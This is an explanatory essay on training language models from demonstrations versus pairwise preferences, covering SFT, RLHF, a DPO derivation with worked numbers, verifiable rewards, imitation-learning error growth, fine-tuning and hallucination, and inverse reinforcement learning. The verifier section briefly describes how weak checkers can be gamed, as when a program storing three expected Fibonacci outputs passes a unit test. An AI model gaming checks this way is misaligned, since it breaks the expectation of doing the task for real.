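# When learning from demonstrations versus pairwise preferences suits training AI systems

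## What are demonstrations and preferences, and how does a model learn from each?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The trained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. For example, it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later phase called post-training, which requires some record of what good behaviour looks like.

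A *demonstration* is an example of an input together with an output that the model should produce or match in quality. A *pairwise preference* is a judgement that one of two outputs for the same input is better. Both remain in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised as recently as September 2026, describes current post-training as a mixture of imitating good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences have different targets, so the same model can end up behaving differently depending on which kind of data its developers collect.

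### One post, two kinds of data

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI paper on training from preferences, started with about three million posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with a summary by its poster, and kept 123,169 of them. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips, including what to bring, before his first ever date. He met the woman at a festival a few days earlier, and they will cycle half an hour to the beach, though the weather is not good enough for swimming. His summary mentions the beach and asks what to bring and what to do. The post and summary together make one demonstration.

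To get a preference from the same post, the researchers showed a labeller two summaries and asked which was better. One might say that the post's writer is going to the beach with a girl he met recently, and the other that this is his first date, they are cycling there, and he is nervous. Labellers judged how faithfully each summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons.

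A demonstration contains much more information than a preference because it gives a whole acceptable output, but it does not show which parts of that output matter. The man's summary calls him "terrified", where the post has him nervous, excited and a bit scared, and a model that copies the summary copies this exaggeration as well as the detail about the beach. A preference holds at most one bit of information, and it concerns only the two texts being compared. But that bit is about quality, and the person giving it need not be able to write a good summary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

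Preferences are also noisy. On a subset of the summary comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. A method that learns from comparisons therefore has to treat each one as evidence about quality that could be wrong.

### Copying the output, or inferring the goal

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ for a given input $x$. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is a number that expresses how good output $y$ is for input $x$, though nobody can look this number up when the output is a summary.

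*Imitation learning* covers any method that learns a policy from demonstrations without access to the rewards. Its simplest form for language models is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of the demonstrated outputs. (Roboticists know the same idea as behaviour cloning.) With $\mathcal{D}$ as the set of demonstrations, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

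Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the demonstrations. A model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens. The loss is large wherever the policy gave a low probability to the token the demonstrator used.

With enough data and a flexible enough policy, this loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrators' frequencies. If six posters in ten end their summaries with a question, the ideal SFT policy does so six times in ten, whether or not readers like it. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one reason SFT can fail to produce what users want. The loss puts probability on every demonstration, including poor ones, and does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as an unusual synonym. Stiennon and colleagues also listed a difficulty that appears only in use, when the model must continue its own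 text rather than a demonstrator's.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses the same demonstrations to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. It represents this goal as a reward function that explains the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. In the Reddit case, an IRL method might infer that posters want to convey their situation and question in very little space, then look for summaries that do this better than the posters' own.

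Inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption that links the two. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) make the strong assumption that the expert's policy has the highest expected reward. They note that methods in this family, which learn a reward and a policy together from the model's own samples, can in some circumstances outperform the demonstrator, whereas SFT only mimics. However, the inferred reward is ambiguous, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

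### Recovering an ordering

Preference methods aim to recover an ordering of outputs, with some sense of how far apart they are. The usual bridge from noisy choices to rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of preferring output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

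The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. If the reward gap is 0, the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being preferred if the gap is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a model can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, not absolute levels.

The formula makes an assumption about people that is doubtful when many of them supply the data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call it unreasonable for judgements pooled across raters, though they adopt it for most of their analysis, as the field generally does. If half the labellers like short summaries and half like full ones, a single scale of quality cannot describe either group well.

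A *reward model* is a learned function that scores an output for a given input. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that gives a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred output in a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one, they fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

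This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the policy using the fitted reward model. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards high-scoring ones. Outputs sampled from the policy being trained are *on-policy data*, as opposed to a fixed dataset from other sources.

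Left to itself, this loop would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly, including strange texts on which its scores mean little. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for straying from a *reference model*, the policy's starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

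The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The reference model is usually the product of SFT, so most preference training starts from a model already trained on demonstrations.

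### From the RLHF objective to DPO

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs using a classification loss, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it from the objective just given.

Fix one input $x$. Moving the penalty inside the average, then dividing by $-\beta$, turns the maximisation into the problem of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

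Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

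The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when its two arguments are equal. The best policy under the RLHF objective is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each output's probability reweighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. Stiennon and colleagues capped their summaries at 48 tokens, and even a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{225}$ texts of that length. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which the best policy changes an output's probability. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

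$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is the same for every output to the same input. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between such outputs, so the term cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(y_w) - \beta\log\rho^*(y_l)\big).$$

The reward has vanished from the right-hand side. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, so that the ratio becomes $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Choosing $\theta$ to make the observed preferences as likely as possible then means minimising the DPO loss:

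$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by $\hat r = \beta\log\rho_\theta$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) writes it as a sum, over the output's tokens, of the difference between two log-probabilities. The models produce these anyway, so the implicit reward takes little computation. The substitution also doesn't reduce the range of preferences that the method can express. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form. Equivalent rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the input, so they lead to the same preferences and the same best policy.

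Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. At the start, when the policy and reference agree, the weight is one half for every pair. It falls to 0.12 once the implicit reward favours the right output by 2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. In the original experiments, a simpler version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. SFT doesn't explicitly push down rejected outputs because its loss doesn't include them. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs' implicit rewards, not on the level of either, which can cause failures of its own.

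### Three answers with known rewards

To illustrate the formulas, suppose the beach post has only three possible summaries, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and that $\beta = 1$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reference × exp(reward) | 1.36 | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Optimal probability | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Log-ratio, optimal to reference | −0.14 | −1.14 | 0.86 |

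The third row sums to $Z = 3.14$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal policy. The share of summary C, the best, more than doubles, while B's share falls by two thirds. Summary A's share falls slightly despite its positive reward, because its factor of 2.72 is less than $Z$.

The optimal policy does not write C every time because the KL penalty would outweigh the extra reward. Always writing C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$, for a net of 0.39. The unchanged reference model nets 0.90, and the optimal policy nets 1.14. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy's share of C rises to 0.73.

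Under Bradley–Terry, a labeller prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1-0) = 0.73$ and C to B with probability 0.88. In the last row of the table, the log-ratio of A exceeds that of B by 1.00, and the log-ratio of C exceeds that of A by 1.00, which are exactly the reward differences. Every entry is 1.14 below the true reward because of $\log Z$, the term that cancels when one entry is subtracted from another. The two preference probabilities determine the differences between the log-ratios, and the requirement that the policy's three probabilities sum to one determines their actual values. Given enough comparisons, DPO can therefore find the optimal policy without being given the rewards.

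Demonstrations would give a different result. If posters wrote A, B and C in the proportions 70, 20 and 10, SFT would settle on probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, although C is the best summary. How much demonstrations reveal about a goal depends on what one may assume about the demonstrators. An IRL method that assumed the posters were perfect maximisers could not account for those proportions. Perfect maximisers would write C every time, which would identify the best summary but not the order of A and B. If the posters instead wrote the three summaries with probabilities 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47, and the analyst knew that they followed the KL-regularised objective with this $\beta$ and this reference, the analyst could recover the reward gaps from the log-ratios, using demonstrations alone.

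Demonstrations can also be turned into preference pairs. Shaikh and colleagues took fewer than ten demonstrations from a user, had the model attempt the same tasks, and labelled each demonstration as preferred to each attempt. They then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Because no human compared the texts, the labels rest entirely on the assumption that the user's text is better than the model's. This is plausible for a personal email style, but less so where the model already writes better than the user.

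### Verifiers, and three meanings of "verifiable"

Some tasks offer a third source of reward, a *verifier*, which is a procedure that checks whether an output is correct, such as a unit test, a proof checker or an answer key. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) takes its reward from a verifier instead of a model of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open post-training project, introduced the name. Its method kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics problems, the function extracted the final number and compared it with the known answer. For instructions with a precise constraint, a small program for each type of constraint tested whether the output complied. According to Lambert, many later reasoning models were trained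 without the KL penalty because policies proved less prone to exploit verifiable rewards.

"Verifiable" has at least three meanings, and a task can be verifiable in one sense but not another. Tasks therefore don't divide neatly into verifiable ones, where a program supplies the training signal, and the rest, where people must supply it.

Outputs are either right or wrong in a *binary task*, but better or worse by degrees in a *ranked task* such as summarization. Suppose a checker passed summaries A and C and failed B. The optimal policy would raise the probabilities of A and C by the same factor, keeping their old ratio of 5 to 2, because a pass mark doesn't record that C is better.

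Another meaning is that a machine can easily check outputs. RLVR requires this, but the check does not always involve a known answer. Lambert recalls that the method was nearly named after "ground truth" rewards. The name changed because a unit test can accept many different correct programs that no one has written down in advance.

The remaining meaning is that judging an output is easier than producing a good one. Swamy and colleagues call this the *generation–verification gap* and note that computer scientists widely conjecture that it exists for many problems. The gap can exist even when no program is involved, and it explains why a labeller who writes dull summaries can still pick the better of two.

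| Task | Right or wrong? | Cheap machine check? | Easier to judge than to produce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the key |
| Making a correct program run faster | No, by degrees | Yes, with a timer | Yes |
| Trivia question without a key | Yes | No | Hardly: both take the same knowledge |
| Summary of a post | No, by degrees | No | Often |

The answers in such a table depend on the checker as much as on the task. The mathematics verifier in *Tulu 3* checked only the final number, so faulty reasoning that reached the right number earned full reward. The example unit test in Lambert's textbook checks a Fibonacci function at only three inputs (0, 1 and 10), so a program that just stored those three results would pass. How much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one also depends on the judge. A reader can easily spot an invented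 detail in a summary of the beach post, but only if they know the post.

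## When is copying demonstrations enough?

When supervised fine-tuning succeeds, the policy does about as well as its demonstrators by any measure of quality, including one that nobody has managed to write down. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, express this as an inequality. Let $r$ be any score between 0 and 1, $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ the copy. Then

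$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r] - D_H(\hat\pi,\pi_E),$$

where the Hellinger distance $D_H$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. A developer who cannot define a good summary can therefore still get summaries about as good as those in the data. But the guarantee follows the demonstrator's score, so mediocre demonstrators give a mediocre policy.

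Copying requires a competent demonstrator. Keeping the learned policy close to the demonstrator's also requires demonstrations that cover the situations the learned policy will encounter, and a *policy class* (the set of policies that training can choose from) that includes the demonstrator's policy.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a copied policy departs from its demonstrator on 1% of steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one slip is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The loss depends on whether the policy can recover. If it recovers immediately, it loses one step in 100 on average. If a slip ruins everything after it, the expected loss is about 37 steps. With the same slip rate and no recovery, a 10-step task loses about half a step on average, so a task ten times as long loses about seventy times as many steps.

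Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator meets, its total loss over $H$ steps can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as $\epsilon H^2$. The policy's own actions determine its later inputs, so one mistake can lead it into situations that no demonstration covered. This can violate the assumption in ordinary supervised learning that inputs in use resemble the training inputs. A language model has the same problem because it continues its own text. Rohatgi and colleagues count the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have suspected that next-token prediction has a fundamental limit.

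Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had a person steer a kart round a floating track in the racing game Super Tux Kart, and trained a simple model to predict the steering from the screen. Training on more laps did not make the model fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike and did not teach the model how to recover from its own mistakes.

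Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing demonstrations:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

With one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against one, a position missing from the demonstrations, and DAgger taught it to get free. In the third test, which was closer to language modelling, a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and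 DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain was small, perhaps because the previous guess was only a small part of the input.

DAgger's guarantee replaces $\epsilon H^2$ with roughly $u\epsilon H$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If recovery is quick, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. If one wrong move is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who remains available to answer questions, so it can't be run on a dataset of old Reddit summaries alone.

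### When task length stops mattering

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case. They studied tasks with a finite number $|\mathcal{S}|$ of states, in which the right action in a state may change from step to step. With $n$ demonstrations, every algorithm has some task on which it loses on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/n$, even if it can query the demonstrator as DAgger does. Plain cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always acts the same way in the same situation. In states it has never visited, the learner lacks information about both what the demonstrator would do and where its own actions would lead. Telling the learner how actions change the state helps with the second problem, and for a deterministic demonstrator it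 cuts the growth to at most $H^{3/2}$.

Four years later, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained a much better result for the loss that SFT actually uses. Earlier analyses had mostly counted the steps on which the copy and the demonstrator disagreed. Foster and colleagues analysed the log-loss instead. For a deterministic demonstrator, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

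$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $R$ is the largest total reward possible, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. For neural networks, which have infinitely many settings, another measure of complexity replaces $\log|\Pi|$. The horizon $H$ does not appear in the bound. If $R=1$ and the logarithm is 10, then 8,000 demonstrations limit the loss to 0.01, whether each has 100 steps or 10,000.

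The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Summing the log-loss over a demonstration's steps gives the negative log-probability of the entire demonstration, so cloning is maximum-likelihood estimation on whole runs. Standard theory then bounds its squared Hellinger error by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, regardless of run length. With a deterministic demonstrator, that error limits the chance that the copy disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whichever of the two is in control, because their runs coincide until the first disagreement. The proof therefore avoids the factor of $H$ that the older argument introduced when moving from the demonstrator's situations to the copy's.

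Even under the theorem, a policy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will make at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step runs. But the theorem implies that cloning with enough long demonstrations will not produce such a policy, because cloning controls the chance of any mistake in the whole run.

This result depends heavily on three assumptions. The demonstrator's policy must belong to the class $\Pi$. The total reward must stay bounded as tasks get longer, as when a whole proof receives one pass-or-fail grade. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, so that $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $H$. The table shows how the guaranteed loss grows with task length when the last two assumptions change.

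| | Shared parameters | Separate rules for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded total reward | No growth | Proportional to $H$ |
| Reward at every step | Proportional to $H$ | Proportional to $H^2$ |

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case of separate rules with a reward at every step, so the two results agree. Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the demonstrator cannot improve on their bound without further assumptions about the policy class. Querying can still help in particular cases, such as when the demonstrator's first move is very hard to copy but mistakes are easy to correct on the next move.

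Few people would write the same summary twice. When demonstrators are not deterministic, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If every step also has a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$.

In the experiments, longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but they did in a text task where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings need a more complex network. The assumption about the policy class can therefore fail even in text tasks that seem simple.

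### Weak students and noisy teachers

Work since 2024 has not overturned the theorem, but has examined what happens when its assumptions fail. Rohatgi and colleagues considered policy classes that do not contain the demonstrator's policy, as when a small model copies a large one. Log-loss training can then pick a policy much worse than the best one available. If the best policy's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is $\varepsilon^2$, the trained policy's can be of order $\varepsilon^2H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, the trained policy's squared distance could be around 0.1 when the best policy's is 0.0001. They also proved that any objective that sums a loss over tokens can amplify error to this order, even if training includes queries to the demonstrator. A known method avoids this amplification but takes an impractical amount of computation.

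*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a competent demonstrator who makes random errors. At each step, the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ and a source of noise otherwise. Cloning can still match this noisy demonstrator, but the number of demonstrations needed to match the underlying good policy can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 1% noise, this factor is under 3 for 100 steps but over 20,000 for 1,000 steps.

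The number grows only polynomially if the learner can query what the noisy demonstrator would do at each point in the learner's own outputs. Language-model developers call this *on-policy distillation*. A student model generates an output, and a teacher model supplies its own next-token probabilities at each token. This is close to DAgger, with a model as the demonstrator.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the methods on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the working written out. Cloning learned fastest from a clean teacher. They then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with a probability of 20%, and once one token was corrupted, they corrupted every token after it. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million interactions with it. A variant in which the student always wrote its most probable token, instead of sampling, reached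 perfect accuracy.

On school mathematics problems, every on-policy method beat cloning even with the ordinary teacher, which got about 60% right. The student had 270 million parameters and the teacher had 1 billion, so the assumption that the student can represent its teacher was doubtful. The noisy teacher in this test got no answers right, so that comparison is extreme.

Robots add a further difficulty because their controls vary continuously. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic copied policy can grow exponentially with task length, even if the system naturally damps small disturbances. Predicting several actions at once or using more varied demonstrations can help. Text avoids this particular problem because tokens are discrete. The exponential growth is a worst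 case, and Foster and colleagues saw none in their walking simulation, even though its controls were continuous. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey of the field, recommends testing copied policies on full tasks, since a low prediction error does not guarantee success.

### Does copying answers teach a model to make things up?

Copying demonstrations causes trouble on factual questions, even when the answer is only a few tokens long. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote out the argument at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Goldberg gave little weight to an older complaint, that copying one answer penalises other correct ones. The more serious problem is that the trainer does not know which facts the model already has.

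Suppose a demonstration answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". If the model picked up this fact in pre-training, the demonstration strengthens an existing link. If it did not, the model might memorise the pair, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it might learn to give a specific place name whenever someone asks for one, with or without any basis. When the demonstrator uses information that the model lacks, the model can copy the confident form of the answers but not their accuracy.

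Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and an invented answer will usually score badly. Goldberg suggested a high reward for correct answers, a lower one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for errors, but warned that the balance is hard to get right. Some demonstrations may still have to come first, because reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it.

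One reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, contradicted it. In those results, the SFT models made things up less often than both the base models and the RLHF models. Another reader replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model. But comparing finished models could not show whether unfamiliar facts caused them to make things up.

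In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the base model each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples. They labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never produced it, and grouped the rest by how reliably it produced them. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

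The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts had fallen from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, it had fallen from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained only on reliably known facts hardly changed, going from 40.5% to 40.0% overall. Across all the mixtures, accuracy fell almost linearly as the model fitted more unknown facts.

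These results support the practical warning, but not necessarily Schulman's explanation. Accuracy could fall because the model has learned to guess, or because training on new facts has damaged its memory of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate these causes. They first reproduced the effect in newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other well-known facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

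Kaplan and colleagues then taught models invented facts about things with either realistic names or random identifiers. A model that learned that "Bergadena" is in Greece started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With random identifiers, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. A general habit of guessing should not depend on how the new names look, so interference between similar facts explains the damage better. However, the model could originally answer all the test questions, so the experiment does not show whether fine-tuning makes a model guess more on questions it never could answer, which Goldberg also worried about.

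Kaplan and colleagues' remedy still uses demonstrations. They train briefly on known facts, save a copy of the model, and then continue training with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's, similar to the KL penalty in RLHF. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. On 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, where the facts were incidental, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers less helpful. Since changing how SFT works can limit forgetting, forgetting alone is not a reason to replace demonstrations with preferences.

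### Style, format and ability

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can learn to answer well from a small number of demonstrations. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without any preference training. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *LIMA* proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. But the judges preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57% of cases, so the result doesn't show that a few demonstrations work as well as the other methods developers used.

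Later experiments support part of this view. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only a model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, it learned the question-answering format but almost none of the new facts, so format and facts are partly separable. But the same model could learn about 95% of the new facts when all its parameters were updated, so fine-tuning can teach more than style. Even with carefully written examples, the choice of facts matters. Gekhman and colleagues got 43.6% accuracy by training on facts that the model recalled only some of the time, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always recalled.

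Other developers hoped to improve their models cheaply by copying a stronger chatbot. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet targeted tests found that the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the copied data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style more than its accuracy. Goldberg had predicted much of this a month earlier, reasoning that because the two models have learned different facts, the copy learns to give answers it has no basis for and may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

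The 2023 finding applied to broad imitation by small models, and does not rule out passing ability from one model to another. Copying a stronger model is now routine, including for long reasoning traces. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes it as a common way to train terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The demonstrations record each of the teacher's commands and the computer's response, so the student gets examples of how to do the work, whereas a chatbot's reply to a factual question contains only the finished answer.

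## What is gained by inferring the goal behind demonstrations?

The cloned kart driver kept falling off the track because its training laps included no recoveries. A learner given the goal of staying on the track could have worked out the missing steering. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer such goals from demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the demonstrator acts optimally.

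The main argument for inferring the goal is that it can be much simpler than the behaviour that serves it. A driving policy needs an action for every arrangement of traffic, whereas the goal might be a short list of priorities, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A learner should therefore need fewer examples to learn the goal than to learn the policy, and the goal still applies when the traffic changes.

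### Learning a driving style in two minutes

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this argument into an algorithm. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as being in the right lane or having just hit a car. The expert's weights $w$ are unknown. A policy's expected reward is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, counting later steps for less. Two policies with the same $\mu$ earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so the learner can match the expert's performance by matching these $k$ totals. It does this in a loop:

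1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Return to step 2 until no weights give the expert more than a small lead.

Some mixture of the collected policies then performs nearly as well as the expert. The number of demonstrations that guarantees this depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

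In one test, the expert moved around a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave rewards. The algorithm came close to the expert's score after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the methods that copied actions needed. In another, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style recognisably.

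The comparison favours IRL in some ways. In the grid test, the features corresponded exactly to the regions that could hold rewards, and the algorithm could solve for the best policy under any weights. In the driving test, the researchers chose the final policy by inspecting the candidates. The learned weights also need not be the driver's real priorities. In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, yet the weights gave collisions a small positive reward. Abbeel and Ng stressed that their guarantee requires only matching feature totals, not recovering the true reward.

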